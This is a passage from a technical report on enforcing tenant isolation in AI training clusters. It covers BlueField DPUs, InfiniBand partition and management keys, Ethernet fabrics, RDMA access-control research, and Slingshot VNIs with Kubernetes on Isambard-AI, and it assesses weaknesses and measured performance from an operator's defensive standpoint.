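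### Measured speeds

NVIDIA tested BlueField-3 in restricted mode for both deployment guides, each time between two servers with 200 Gb/s ports:

| Test | 2025 guide (OVN) | 2026 guide (HBN) |
|---|---|---|
| TCP, 16 parallel streams | 195 Gb/s | 183 Gb/s |
| RDMA writes, large messages | 236 Gb/s | 179 to 231 Gb/s |
| RDMA read, typical delay | 13.8 microseconds | 3.7 microseconds |

These results show that a card can apply a virtual network's rules and still move data at about the speed of its port. NVIDIA did not repeat the tests on the same servers without the rules, so the results don't measure how much the rules reduce performance. The 236 Gb/s figure is also odd, because the 2025 guide describes a single 200 Gb/s uplink per server, which could not carry that much. The 2026 setup has two uplinks per server, so its 231 Gb/s is at least possible.

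The 2025 guide's test of isolation between tenants is weaker still. The isolation may well work, but the test does not establish that it does. A blue server tries to connect to an address in the red network and gets the error "Connection refused", which the guide treats as proof of isolation. But both tenants use the same address range, so the blue server may have reached another blue machine, or itself. A refusal normally means that some machine answered, whereas the connection would have timed out if the DPU had dropped the packet.

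Haryachyy independently measured the slower path, in which the Arm cores examine every packet. He ran VPP, an open-source packet-processing program, on a BlueField-3 with two 100 Gb/s ports and filtered traffic from a separate generator. On a 100 Gb/s port, the cores processed frames of 256 bytes or more at line rate. They processed 52 million packets a second with 128-byte frames, or 64 per cent of line rate, and about 59 million with 64-byte frames, or 41 per cent.

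The Arm cores' packet rate is higher than one might expect from software. A 400 Gb/s card sending gradients in 4,096-byte packets handles only 12.2 million packets a second, a fifth of the rate the cores reached with tiny frames. However, Haryachyy's ports were too slow to show whether the cores could also move 400 Gb/s of data, and his traffic ran between the card's two network ports, not to the host.

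Software filtering of back-end traffic seems infeasible on a Vera Rubin tray, whose back-end paths can carry about 195 million such packets a second, more than three times the highest rate Haryachyy measured. BlueField-4 has 64 newer cores, and NVIDIA says it has six times the computing power of BlueField-3, but all the gradients would still have to pass through an 800 Gb/s connection. The Arm cores can inspect front-end traffic closely if an operator wants that, but on the back end they can only prepare rules for hardware to apply.

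### Scale-In and what has shipped

In August 2026 NVIDIA introduced Scale-In, a front-end network in which BlueField-4 handles security, storage access and server management. Astra extends Scale-In's policies to the back-end network. Albertson (2026), in *AI networking adds security*, reports that in September NVIDIA announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell, a runtime for AI agents, with a monitor called Sentry, and that in October it added a reference design that runs OpenShell on Vera Rubin machines with BlueField-4. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, describes Sentry as a hardware-based watchdog.

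In Albertson's November report, NVIDIA's Gilad Shainer says operators need to keep agents inside their sandboxes and monitor activity in memory and storage. These measures matter more for a cluster that runs agents than for the training job. They add ways to observe a program but do not change who controls the rules on the gradient exchange.

NVIDIA says that DOCA can detect threats up to 1,000 times faster than other agentless software and enforce network and file policies at up to 800 Gb/s. Both figures are upper limits, and detection speed is little indication of how many attacks Argus misses.

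Operators can use the BlueField-3 part of this now. Restricted mode and DPF have public documentation, and the 2026 guide covers a release from July. For Astra, the best public evidence is a live demonstration at the August conference, where ServeTheHome saw a BlueField-4 in a Vera Rubin system display all the ConnectX-9 cards and their traffic. This shows that the links between the cards work and the DPU can monitor the back end. A convincing test of enforcement would give an attacker root on the host and have them try to reach another tenant. NVIDIA's posts on Astra include no such test and name no customer that uses Astra.

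NVIDIA describes Astra as the first time a DPU has controlled all of a server's network traffic, but this is true at most for NVIDIA's own products. ServeTheHome points out that the largest cloud companies already rely on DPUs. Amazon's DPUs, called Nitro cards, handle networking and storage for its servers, and customers cannot configure them. Amazon's GPU servers also exchange data through Nitro cards, using Elastic Fabric Adapter and Amazon's own transport protocol instead of RoCE. Amazon therefore had an enforcement point outside the host for this traffic years before Astra. Astra adds a version that other providers can buy.

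### The DPU as a target

Moving the check to a DPU means trusting the DPU, its firmware, and the people who manage it. DPF requires the same root password on the management controller of every DPU it manages, and the deployment guide tells the administrator to store that password in a settings file. This has the same flaw as Slurm's shared key, because anyone who obtains the file and can reach the management network controls every enforcement point in the cluster.

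The connection between the DPUs and the policy administrator is exposed too. In the 2025 guide, DPUs fetch their rules from OVN's database over plain TCP, although OVN also supports encrypted connections. An intruder on the management network might be able to alter the rules in transit without breaking into any DPU.

The layout of the 2026 guide's test lab is more worrying. Its worker servers, which the guide treats as untrusted, have addresses on the same management network as the DPUs. At one point the administrator logs in to a DPU from a worker server, using an account whose default password is "ubuntu". Restricted mode does not prevent this, because it closes the connection between the host and its card but leaves the route through the network open. A careful operator would put the worker servers and DPUs on separate management networks, but someone who copied the lab's layout would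 violate NIST's requirement that ordinary machines have no direct access to the network linking the decision and enforcement points.

A compromised DPU could also do more harm than a compromised host agent. Under Astra, the DPU controls both networks, and the access that lets Argus read the process list would probably let an intruder read other parts of the host's memory, including a tenant's data. Host security tools might not detect the intrusion. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium in which a compromise of AI infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without conventional security tools detecting it. NVIDIA's own code has also had serious flaws. In 2025, according to Kerravala, researchers at the security company Wiz found a critical flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit that let programs escape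 from their containers.

A DPU exposes much less to an attacker than a compute node does. The node runs whatever its users bring, while the DPU runs a few services that the operator chose, and in restricted mode a tenant cannot load firmware onto it. An attacker has to find a flaw in those services or steal an administrator's credentials. This is clearly an improvement for a provider with bare-metal tenants, who could switch off a check that ran on the host. The benefit is smaller for a company whose researchers lack root, and such a company might reasonably decide that a second operating system in every server is not worth the work.

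The operator should treat the DPUs as the most sensitive machines in the cluster. They need a separate management network that no host can reach, a different password for each card (which would require a change to DPF), encrypted connections to the rule database, and regular checks that the firmware and mode are correct.

### Clusters without Astra, and traffic a DPU cannot judge

Most existing clusters cannot adopt Astra because it depends on hardware links inside Vera Rubin trays. If the back-end cards are BlueField-3 SuperNICs, operators can use restricted mode instead, which takes some extra power and administrative work. ConnectX-7 and similar cards have no Arm cores to run a separate system, so the nearest equipment outside the tenant's control is the switch at the other end of the cable. A front-end DPU is still worth having in such a cluster because it covers logins, job control and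 any storage traffic on that network.

Encryption limits which rules any of these cards can enforce. NVIDIA says that DOCA Flow can enforce segmentation on encrypted traffic, which makes sense because the outer addresses stay readable. A card can therefore keep one group of servers away from another without reading the contents of their traffic, but it can enforce rules about those contents only if it does the encrypting itself.

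A SuperNIC can't verify that the numbers arriving in a buffer are real gradients, even when they are unencrypted. Astra's rules, like encryption keys, therefore don't stop a hijacked process in the job, because its packets still come from the right interface. Within a job, the implicit trust zone still includes every node that the policy allows to communicate.

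## Switches and fabric managers as enforcement points

A tenant with root on a compute node can often reconfigure the node's network cards, but not the switch at the other end of the cable. Everything the node sends to other nodes over the back end passes through that switch. The switch can check the port a packet arrived on, the addresses in its header and any network label it carries, but it can't identify the process or user that sent the packet.

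As with the interfaces a DPU assigns, the port is the most reliable of these facts because it depends on a cable and not on anything the tenant writes into the packet. The operator therefore needs a record of which server is behind each port, and the switch has to check each packet against that record.

### InfiniBand's subnet manager and partition keys

An InfiniBand fabric's subnet manager discovers the cards and switches, gives each card a local address and configures the routes between them. It also assigns partitions to ports by writing each port's partitions into a table, and a node cannot choose its own partitions. In NIST's terms, the subnet manager is a policy administrator. A person or a cloud provider's control system decides which machines belong together, and often sends that decision through NVIDIA's Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), which runs the subnet manager.

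The rule is a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the other marks a port as a full or limited member. Full members can communicate with everyone in the partition, while limited members can communicate only with full members. A shared service could be a full member and its clients limited members, so the clients could not reach each other. In the training job, every card needs full membership because any card may have to exchange gradients with any other.

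All ports also belong to a default partition, which the subnet manager uses to reach them. According to NVIDIA's *Partitioning*, UFM makes every card a full member of this partition unless an administrator changes the setting. Any two hosts can then communicate through it, even if other partitions separate them. NVIDIA recommends limited membership for all end nodes, which prevents this. If the subnet manager cannot read its partition file, it fails open and gives every port full membership.

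### Checks at the card and at the switch

The receiving card checks the partition key of every packet except subnet management packets. Checks at the switch are optional, according to NVIDIA's switch documentation. If an operator turns them on, the subnet manager also writes each card's partition entries to the switch port the card is plugged into.

The receiving card can confirm that a packet has an acceptable key, but not that the sender had permission to use it. The sending card is supposed to enforce that permission by limiting programs to the partitions in its own table. Without the switch's check, isolation between tenants would depend on a component inside the tenant's own server.

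Oracle rents out bare-metal GB200 servers with an InfiniBand back end and checks partition keys in both the network cards and the switches. The cards accept only signed firmware, so a tenant with root cannot install a version that ignores the partition table. The switches check keys on packets arriving from a host and again on packets leaving for one. When a switch drops a packet for a bad key, it notifies the subnet manager, and Oracle's staff receive an alert. Slingshot's switches can make a similar check, passing a packet only if both cards have permission to use its VNI (Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues, 2025, *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap*).

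Enforcing the partition table depends on identifying each card correctly. The subnet manager identifies each card by a 64-bit number called a GUID. Oracle found that a tenant with root can change this number, although NVIDIA has described GUIDs as hard-coded and nearly impossible to spoof. A tenant could therefore copy the GUID of a card in another customer's partition. At best, the subnet manager would notice the duplicate and disable both cards, which would also cut off the other customer.

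An operator can tie each GUID to a cable by giving the subnet manager a file that lists every switch port and the GUID that should be behind it. If a different GUID appears on a port, the subnet manager disables that port and keeps the genuine card's port enabled. Oracle records the GUIDs when it tests racks at the factory and generates the file automatically. Automation is important because replacing a single card makes the file out of date.

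### Protecting the configuration

The subnet manager sends its control messages over the same fabric that tenants use, which conflicts with NIST's requirement to keep ordinary machines off the network that carries those messages. The InfiniBand specification requires the subnet manager to reach the cards over the fabric, so an operator can't move the messages to a separate management network and has to protect them instead.

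The main protection is the management key, a 64-bit number that the subnet manager stores in each device. A device rejects configuration changes that do not include its key. But the key has several protection levels, and at the lowest level, a device gives its key to anyone who requests its port information. Many fabrics use one key for every device, so one leak exposes them all. Oracle gives each device its own key and replaces the keys daily. Separate keys per port are disabled by default, according to NVIDIA's command reference.

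The key's protection can also lapse during an attack. When a device receives a wrong key, it reports this to the subnet manager and waits for a set period. If the subnet manager does not reply, the device drops its protection so that a replacement subnet manager can take over. An attacker who silenced the subnet manager might therefore be able to reconfigure the device. NVIDIA lets operators make the waiting period infinite, though this presumably makes it harder to recover from a real failure.

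Oracle adds a firewall in the card's firmware that stops the host from sending subnet management packets, and locks this setting before a tenant receives the server. It also limits the rate of other management requests, so tenants cannot easily flood the subnet manager.

NVIDIA now packages such settings into three profiles. Bare Metal Cloud provides partition isolation, and Secured Bare Metal Cloud adds rate limits and full protection of the management keys. NVIDIA describes tenants under Bare Metal Cloud as "cryptographically and logically separated", but partition keys do not encrypt data. Judging by Oracle's experience, a provider whose tenants have root needs the secured profile.

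### Partitions for the 512 cards

The training job needs one partition, with the job's 512 back-end card ports as full members. Each card's table, and the table of the switch port it connects to, needs one entry for the default partition and one for the job.

NVIDIA's *UFM SLURM Integration*, a script that runs on the Slurm controller's machine, adds a job's nodes to a partition before the job begins and removes them when it ends. The default settings don't isolate jobs from each other. They select a static mode that puts every job in the same partition, which is the default partition unless an administrator chooses a key.

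The dynamic mode derives a key from each job's number. Only 32,766 keys are available, so two jobs whose numbers differ by 32,766 would get the same key. At a site that runs 5,000 jobs a day, keys would start to repeat after about six and a half days. A training run that lasts for weeks could then share its partition with another user's job unless the site adds a check for keys in use.

The script also needs UFM credentials, which it reads from a file on the Slurm controller. An attacker who takes over the controller can therefore change the fabric's partitions as well as start jobs.

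A cloud provider can manage partitions for each rental instead of each job. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Partitioning* describes this for Infra Controller, software that manages bare-metal servers. A tenant creates a partition and assigns each server's InfiniBand ports to it. Every 60 seconds, a background program compares these assignments with the fabric and corrects any differences, checking again about a second after a correction. A server is not ready for its tenant until the program confirms the partition, and a released server cannot go to another tenant until the program confirms its removal from the partition.

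This is safer than a script that runs once, because the program also reverses later changes. However, that includes well-meant ones. If a security officer removes a suspicious node through UFM's own interface, the program can add it back within a minute, so the officer has to change the assignment in Infra Controller instead. The program may take up to 60 seconds to act on that change, and in that time one node of the training job could send 24 terabytes. The subnet manager also needs time to update the cards and switch ports.

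Once the tables change, enforcement doesn't depend on the hosts. Every packet still carries the partition key, so the switch should drop the next packet from a removed card, and the RDMA connection should then fail. The operator can remove one server without changing the other 63.

Table size is not a problem for this job, but it can be on shared nodes. *Issues with Assigning 64 PKeys for Each Server in Cluster* (Gesrua) describes an administrator's attempt to put each server in 64 partitions. Only the first 32 worked, because each external port on the QM8790 switch had room for 32 keys. A host with 40 containers, each in its own partition, would exceed that limit. The switch can reach its limit before the card does. Oracle's *16.10 Partitioning Limitations* gives 128 partitions per port for the much older ConnectX-2 card.

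NVIDIA's SHARP feature lets InfiniBand switches add up gradients, which reduces the work left for the nodes. UFM can reserve SHARP resources automatically when a node joins a partition and release them when the last node leaves. A switch has to read gradients to add them, so an operator cannot combine SHARP with encryption whose keys are held only by the network cards at each end.

### Ethernet fabrics

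RoCE fabrics have no subnet manager, so operators build the same separation from ordinary network features. On its RoCE clusters, Oracle blocks a server from the back end until it authenticates through 802.1X, a standard for admitting devices to a network. Oracle's control system then configures the switch port for the tenant's cluster. The authentication equipment is outside the back-end fabric, so this design fits NIST's requirement better than InfiniBand does.

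Juniper's *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric for Multitenancy* describes one way to separate tenants after admission. Each leaf switch (a switch that servers plug into) keeps a separate routing table for each tenant. The switch chooses the table based on the port where a packet arrives, and drops the packet if that table has no route to its destination. The leaf switch wraps packets that cross the fabric in VXLAN, a format that labels each packet with its virtual network, and the leaf at the other end removes the wrapper.

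The server never writes the VXLAN label, so an attacker with root on the server can't directly change it. If servers attach their own labels, such as VLAN tags, the operator has to configure each switch port to reject any label its server isn't allowed to use. Otherwise a tenant could enter another tenant's network by changing the label.

In Juniper's layout, the first card of every server connects to the first leaf switch, the second card to the second leaf, and so on. If all 64 nodes of the training job connect to the same eight leaves, the job needs one routing table on each leaf, with 64 ports in each table. The three arrangements compare as follows:

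| | InfiniBand with Slurm scripts | InfiniBand with Infra Controller | Ethernet with routing tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the job needs | One partition key | One partition key | One routing table on each of eight leaf switches |
| Members | 512 card ports | 512 card ports | 512 switch ports |
| Who adds them | A script, before the job starts | A background program, after the tenant assigns the ports | The provider's control system |
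| Who removes them | A second script, after the job ends | The same program, after the tenant releases the servers | The provider's control system |

Juniper warns that routing tables on the switches are "not sufficient for complete isolation" when tenants share a server. A program on one tenant's GPU might send packets through another tenant's network card, and the packets would then enter that tenant's network. The switch could not detect the mistake because the card would match the port. Juniper suggests setting environment variables that tell communication libraries which card to use, but mainly for test labs. A job can change its own environment variables, so they can prevent accidental use of the wrong card but can't stop a malicious job. The training job avoids this problem because it doesn't share its nodes.

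A switch with an access list can apply a finer rule, comparing each packet's addresses, protocol and ports with a list of permitted combinations. Listing each sender-receiver pair in the training job separately would take 261,632 rules, although address ranges could reduce this to a handful. Ordinary access lists can't express rules about RDMA operations. *JANUS* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an operator who wants to let one machine read another's memory but not write to it. Both operations use the same addresses and port, so an ordinary list has to permit both or block both.

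### Bedrock's checks on RDMA connections

*Bedrock* (Xing, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) tried to give a switch this finer information. It used a programmable switch that could read RDMA headers, and had separate defences against attackers on other machines and attackers on the victim's own machine.

For other machines, the switch records which address belongs behind each port. If an attacker sends a packet with the victim's address, the switch drops it because it came through the wrong port. If the attacker uses their own address, the receiving card rejects the packet because the address does not match the open connection.

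The port can't distinguish between programs that share a machine, so Bedrock adds a check in the host's kernel. An eBPF program records which process creates each queue pair. When a process connects its queue pair, the eBPF program replaces the destination number the process supplied with the number of the process's own queue pair. The switch looks up this number in a table of registered connections and inserts the correct destination before forwarding the packet. A process that names someone else's queue pair as its destination therefore still reaches only the queue pair registered for its own connection.

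Access control reduced performance only slightly. Setting up a connection took 7.11 milliseconds instead of 7.04. In a standard read and write benchmark, requests took 3.2 per cent longer on average and throughput fell by 1.0 per cent. With the largest rule set that fitted, access control took up 68.75 per cent of the switch's TCAM, the scarce memory it uses to match ranges of addresses. The servers had 25 Gb/s cards, a sixteenth as fast as those in the training job, so the results provide little evidence about performance on a modern back end at full load.

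Bedrock also required turning off RDMA's own checksum, because the switch changed the destination number and could not recalculate the checksum. Xing and colleagues consider RDMA's checksum redundant, since Ethernet has one too. But Ethernet switches normally recalculate theirs at each hop, so the Ethernet checksum may miss damage that occurs inside a switch. Losing RDMA's checksum therefore matters for a job that sums gradients across 512 GPUs.

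A bare-metal tenant with root access can remove the eBPF program from their own kernel, but not the switch's record of ports and addresses. Bedrock therefore depends on the host for information about processes, even though a switch enforces the result.

### From the switch to the card

JANUS moves RDMA access lists from the switch to a BlueField-3 DPU. Its rules can specify the queue pair, the type of operation and the memory address, as well as the sender and receiver. The card checks every packet on a set of small parallel processors, separate from its Arm cores. Chen and colleagues compared it with Bedrock, using 300,000 rules on the DPU and ports of 200 Gb/s:

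| | Throughput, model-training traffic | Throughput, small requests | Delay for the slowest 1 per cent of training packets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access list | 197 Gb/s | 121 Gb/s | 3.64 microseconds |
| JANUS | 195 Gb/s | 102 Gb/s | 4.33 microseconds |
| Bedrock | 198 Gb/s | 19.2 Gb/s | 7.06 microseconds |

Chen and colleagues attribute Bedrock's extra delay to traffic between programs on the same host, which has to travel out to the switch and back for a check. Gradients sent between nodes pass through a switch anyway, so JANUS's speed advantage would probably be smaller for training traffic. Chen and colleagues also list packet injection as an attack Bedrock cannot stop, although Bedrock blocked injected packets in Xing and colleagues' own tests.

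JANUS handles rule changes well. The card keeps using the old rules until the complete new set is ready, then switches all at once, so it never checks a packet against a half-finished update. But detailed rules are easy to get wrong. In the paper's example, the rule that should let one machine read a range of memory has the action "deny".

### Coarse rules at the switch, fine rules at the node

CJ Newburn, an NVIDIA architect, presented this division at a supercomputing conference before JANUS existed. In *Zero trust ingredients for a modern data center* (Newburn, 2023), switches enforce coarse rules between nodes, and control groups enforce finer rules between processes. Another diagram gives each container its own virtual card on a DPU. The slides are a design sketch with no measurements. The virtual cards have proved a better choice than the control groups, which do not restrict which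 machines a process may reach.

NVIDIA's *What Infrastructure Belongs in a Zero-Trust Multitenant AI Network?* (2026) requires operators to enforce separation in the fabric, but also recommends the BlueField DPU as the isolation enforcement point. The two recommendations are compatible if the switch separates tenants and the DPU applies narrower rules within each tenant. A mistake in a DPU rule could then expose a tenant's nodes to each other, but not to another tenant.

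The value of process-level rules depends on who shares a node. In the training job, each switch port serves a single job, so these rules would add little to the separation between tenants. On a node with 40 containers, the port identifies only the group, so the operator needs process-level rules to separate the containers from each other.

Suppose an attacker gains root on one of the job's 64 nodes. A properly configured switch still confines the node to the job's partition, even if the attacker has disabled every host agent. But the attacker can send packets to the other 63 nodes until the operator removes the node's eight cards from that partition. The switch will pass these packets because they have the right key and come from the right port.

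## A complete chain: Slingshot and Kubernetes on Isambard-AI

A switch can check a label that a node's network card adds to each packet, which lets it distinguish between containers that share a node and therefore a switch port. Slingshot, a supercomputer network from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), uses such labels. *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes using Slingshot on Isambard-AI, the Bristol supercomputer with the single sign-on design, to give each Kubernetes job its own isolated network. The work builds on software by Friese and colleagues. The chain of checks starts with a line in the job's description and ends at the switch.

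### Virtual networks and CXI services

Slingshot consists of Rosetta switches and Cassini network cards, which carry up to 200 Gb/s per port. Its two access controls are virtual network identifiers (VNIs) and CXI services. A VNI is a 16-bit number in each packet's header, and two programs can communicate only if they use the same VNI. A CXI service, named after the card's software interface, is a record in the card's kernel driver that lists who may use the card, which VNIs they may use and how much of the card's resources they may take. Only root can create a CXI service.

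Before a program can send data, it has to open an RDMA endpoint, a set of queues on the card with the same role as a queue pair. The program gives the driver a CXI service ID and a VNI. The driver opens the endpoint only if the service lists the program as a member and includes that VNI.

Programs reach the card through a library called libfabric. According to its *fi_cxi* manual, a Slingshot endpoint doesn't need a separate connection for each peer. One endpoint can exchange data with every other endpoint on its VNI. If each of the 512 processes in the training job opened one endpoint, the drivers would make 512 checks, compared with 130,816 for a design that approves each pair of cards. However, the driver only admits each process to a network and doesn't approve particular pairs of processes.

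The driver originally identified a service's members by Linux user or group number. When Slurm starts a job, its plugin creates a service on each card and enters the job owner's user number as the only member (Nordby, *setup_nic.c*). This suits Slurm on Isambard, which has separate Unix accounts for each project.

### Why user numbers fail for containers

Container network policies don't cover RDMA traffic, including Slingshot's, so the network card's driver has to do the check. Friese and colleagues found two problems with basing that check on user IDs.

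The first is that a container can have its own set of user IDs. A user with root inside the container, but no special rights on the node, can switch to any ID in that set. The original driver accepts the ID the process has inside the container, so the user can pass as a member of any CXI service.

Changing the driver to read the node's own user numbers would stop this impersonation but expose the second problem. Kubernetes keeps its own list of users and runs all containers under one Linux account, so the driver would see the same number for every container and could not tell tenants apart.

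Friese and colleagues instead added a third kind of member, the container's network namespace. The kernel gives each namespace a number. When a process requests an endpoint, the modified driver looks up the process's namespace number and compares it with the one in the CXI service. Software outside the container assigns the namespace, so a user inside can't change its number the way they could change a user number.

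Containers in the same pod share a network namespace, so they have the same permissions. Pods that use the node's own network also share a namespace, so the driver could not tell them apart. This is another reason to reject such pods at admission.

### From annotation to switch

A job on Isambard-AI gets its network in six steps:

1. The job's description carries the annotation "vni: true". The user can write it, or a template or admission policy can add it.
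2. A controller in the cluster detects the annotated job and calls the VNI service. This service picks an unused number from its database and reserves it for the job.
3. Kubernetes creates the pods. While a node sets up each container, a network plugin with elevated privileges reads the number of the container's network namespace, fetches the job's VNI and creates a CXI service that links the two. No user code has started yet.
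4. The program opens an endpoint, and the driver checks its network namespace against the CXI service.
5. The card writes the VNI into every packet the program sends.
6. If the operator has turned on enforcement, the switch drops packets whose VNI the sending or receiving card may not use. The receiving card then delivers each packet only to an endpoint with the right address and VNI.

If the plugin can't get a VNI, the container doesn't start, so this part of the chain fails closed. The database reserves each VNI in a single transaction, so two jobs requesting at once can't get the same one.

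The links correspond to NIST's roles as follows. The roles are an interpretation of the design, not the designers' own labels.

| Link | Zero-trust role | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Annotation | Part of the access request | Once per job |
| Kubernetes API server and admission policies | Policy engine | When someone creates the job |
| VNI service | Policy administrator | At the job's start and end |
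| Network plugin | Policy administrator's agent on the node | At each pod's start and end |
| Card driver | Enforcement point on the control path | When a program opens an endpoint |
| Network card and switch | Enforcement points on the data path | On every packet |

The policy engine is the most debatable entry. The VNI service approves any annotated job as long as a VNI is free, without checking whether the user should have access. The API server handles that earlier, when it determines whether the user may create the job. An operator who wants stricter rules about who may use RDMA would have to add them at the API server.

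Friese and colleagues also designed a way for several jobs to share a VNI. A user creates a named claim, and each job refers to it by name. The version of the plugin available to Watson and colleagues did not support claims, so each job on Isambard-AI had its own network.

### Jobs without the annotation

The plugin ignores pods that don't request a VNI, so someone has to make sure the annotation is on the right object. One of Watson and colleagues' two uses for the system was FRIDGE, a closed environment for research on sensitive data such as medical records. Its job templates include the annotation, so researchers don't have to add it.

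The other was hosting large language models for users such as the UK AI Security Institute. The user describes a service, and a program called KubeRay creates the cluster object that owns the pods. The plugin looks for the annotation only on a pod's direct owner, so an annotation on the user's description has no effect. Watson and colleagues wrote an admission policy that adds the annotation to each new cluster object. If Kubernetes can't apply the policy, it refuses to create the object.

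A pod without a VNI may still reach the network if it can open the card's device file. When a program doesn't specify a CXI service, libfabric looks for one named in the program's settings, then one that lists the program's user ID, then one that lists its group ID, and finally one open to everyone.

Slingshot's default service is open to everyone. According to Flux's *Slingshot Interconnect*, the design document for the scheduler on the El Capitan supercomputer, programs on that service share two VNIs, and other users can inject messages into their traffic. HPE recommends disabling the default service. With it disabled, a pod without the annotation should get no RDMA access, which is the safe outcome.

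Some Kubernetes sites may have left the default service on. In 2025, Davi and Treger presented HPE's own Kubernetes support in *HPE Slingshot in the Kubernetes Ecosystem*. The component that manages VNIs was not yet ready, so they suggested using the default service in the interim to let pods communicate, with all of them on a shared VNI.

The search by user number could also be a problem, because the modified driver still accepts the older kind of service. If a Slurm job and a Kubernetes pod shared a node, a user with root in the container might be able to switch to the Slurm user's number and use that job's service. Watson and colleagues reserved a group of nodes where Slurm could not schedule user jobs, which should also prevent this.

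### What the switch filter covers

Slingshot's fabric manager, the software that configures the switches, controls the last check. *Dynamic Network Perimeterization* (Walker, Khalsa and colleagues, 2025) describes how an administrator first reserves a range of VNIs for a tenant or scheduler, such as 200 for nodes on six switch ports, then turns some or all of that range into a filter on those ports. HPE's Slingshot Network Operator, included with the fabric manager since release 2.3.0, can do this automatically when a tenant gains or loses nodes.

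These filters can be much coarser than the driver's check. If all the Kubernetes nodes share the same VNI range, the switch accepts any VNI in that range from any of them, and only the drivers and cards keep one job out of another's network. An attacker with root on a node could create a CXI service for another job's VNI, but the switch would still block access to networks outside the range, such as those of Slurm jobs elsewhere on the machine.

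A filter for each job would be stricter. The fabric manager can change filters while the network is running, but neither Friese and colleagues nor Watson and colleagues describe the VNI service changing them.

### Isolation tests on Isambard-AI

Watson and colleagues tested the chain with a small program that bounces messages between two endpoints. Two containers with the same VNI could communicate, both on one node and across two nodes. When the researchers changed the VNI on one side, communication stopped. They then gave a third container a victim's CXI service ID and VNI, and had it try to snoop on traffic between two other containers. The driver refused to open an endpoint because the third container was in the wrong network namespace.

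The snooping test is the most informative because it shows that an ordinary container can't gain access just by learning the right numbers. A leaked VNI is therefore less dangerous than a leaked memory key. Watson and colleagues call the snooping test a preliminary penetration test, and the attacker did not have root on the node.

The tests provide little evidence about the switch. Endpoints with different VNIs can't communicate even without a switch filter, because the receiving card also compares VNIs. Watson and colleagues don't say whether the filters were on. To test them, someone would need to take over a node, create a CXI service for a forbidden VNI and see whether the packets got through.

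### The cost in speed and delay

Friese and colleagues measured their design on two nodes with Arm processors. Throughput and latency stayed within 1 per cent of the baseline, a difference they attribute to normal variation between runs. This is expected because the driver makes its check before any data moves and the card handles the VNI in hardware.

They also measured how long Kubernetes took to start, run and delete very short jobs. In a ramp test, they increased submissions from one job a second to ten, held that rate and then reduced it. The VNI software increased the median delay by 3.5 per cent. When they submitted 500 jobs at once, it increased the median delay by 1.6 per cent. Kubernetes itself caused most of the waiting in both tests. Each job had only one container, so the results don't show how long a 64-node job would take to get all its permissions.

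On Isambard-AI, small messages took about 3.11 microseconds between Kubernetes containers, with or without isolation, and about 2.22 microseconds on bare metal. Isolation therefore added no measurable delay, but running under Kubernetes added about 0.89 microseconds. Watson and colleagues attribute this to traffic crossing the network namespace boundary. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that RDMA bypasses the kernel, and Friese and colleagues found no such gap on their own nodes. The cause may be something else in the Isambard setup.

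Peak bandwidth reached Slingshot's limit of 200 Gb/s in every configuration. The extra delay of 0.89 microseconds would hardly affect a training job that sends large blocks of gradients. A 100-megabyte message takes 4 milliseconds at that speed, so the delay adds about 0.02 per cent. It would matter more for programs that exchange many small messages and wait for each reply.

Watson and colleagues also served Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, from two nodes with four GPUs each. With isolation on, the model produced about three times as many tokens per second as with the site's recommended setup. They say they had inadvertently optimised their own setup, so the result is not evidence that isolation makes a model faster.

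### Privileged pods and scarce hardware

The most serious weakness is that Watson and colleagues ran Kubernetes jobs that use Slingshot in a namespace with the "privileged" security level, which places no restrictions on pods. To use Slingshot, a container must mount libraries from the node's own file system, and Kubernetes' stricter levels forbid this. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the privileged level creates a broad attack surface and undermines the cluster's isolation.

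Anyone who could submit any pod to that namespace could request root access to the node. They could then enter another container's network namespace or create their own CXI service, and the driver's check would no longer stop them. FRIDGE's researchers submit jobs through a separate interface with prepared templates, which may limit what they can request. Watson and colleagues suggest admission policies as a better solution. Such a policy could allow the few mounts Slingshot needs and reject everything else.

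A network card can also serve at most three pods with VNIs. Each pod needs a CXI service, which takes one of the card's pools of triggered list entries, and only three pools per card are available to users. These entries hold operations that the card starts by itself when a condition is met. The training job would be unaffected, because it needs only one service on each card, but on a node where 40 containers share one card, 37 would have to do without RDMA.

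Watson and colleagues propose letting several pods share a CXI service, since one service can include several VNIs. This would use fewer pools but could weaken the check, because the driver lets any member of a service use any VNI in it. Sharing seems safe for pods of the same job, which share a VNI anyway, but not for pods of different tenants.

The installation is also hard to maintain because it depends on several loosely connected components. One of them, the tool that gives containers access to the card, has had no project activity for more than a year. The changes to the driver and libraries should become easier to install, because HPE is adding them to release candidates for version 14 of Slingshot's host software.

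### Running out of identifiers

FRIDGE's jobs run as workflows, and Kubernetes keeps a workflow's record after its pods finish. The VNI service releases a VNI only when someone deletes that record. On Isambard-AI, finished workflows therefore kept their VNIs and gradually used up the supply.

How quickly the VNIs run out depends on the size of the pool. By default, Flux uses numbers 1,024 to 65,535, a pool of 64,512 VNIs. A site that ran 5,000 workflows a day and never deleted any would use up a pool of that size in about 13 days. It would use up a tenant's range of 200, as in Walker and colleagues' example, in less than an hour. New jobs that need a VNI would then fail to start, so a user could block others by submitting many short workflows.

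Watson and colleagues now set a time limit after which Kubernetes deletes finished workflows. This frees their VNIs but also removes records that an auditor of a sensitive-data environment might need, so they plan to look into archiving the workflows. A VNI quota for each project would help stop anyone from deliberately using up the supply.

### The 30-second wait

Reusing a VNI too early could put two jobs on the same network. Kubernetes can mark a job as finished while some of its pods are still shutting down, and those pods may still have open endpoints. If the VNI service gave their VNI to a new job then, the old pods could exchange traffic with the new ones.

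Friese and colleagues therefore keep a released VNI out of use for more than 30 seconds. The plugin also limits pod shutdown to 30 seconds, after which Kubernetes kills the pod. Any pod still using the VNI should therefore be gone before the VNI returns to the pool.

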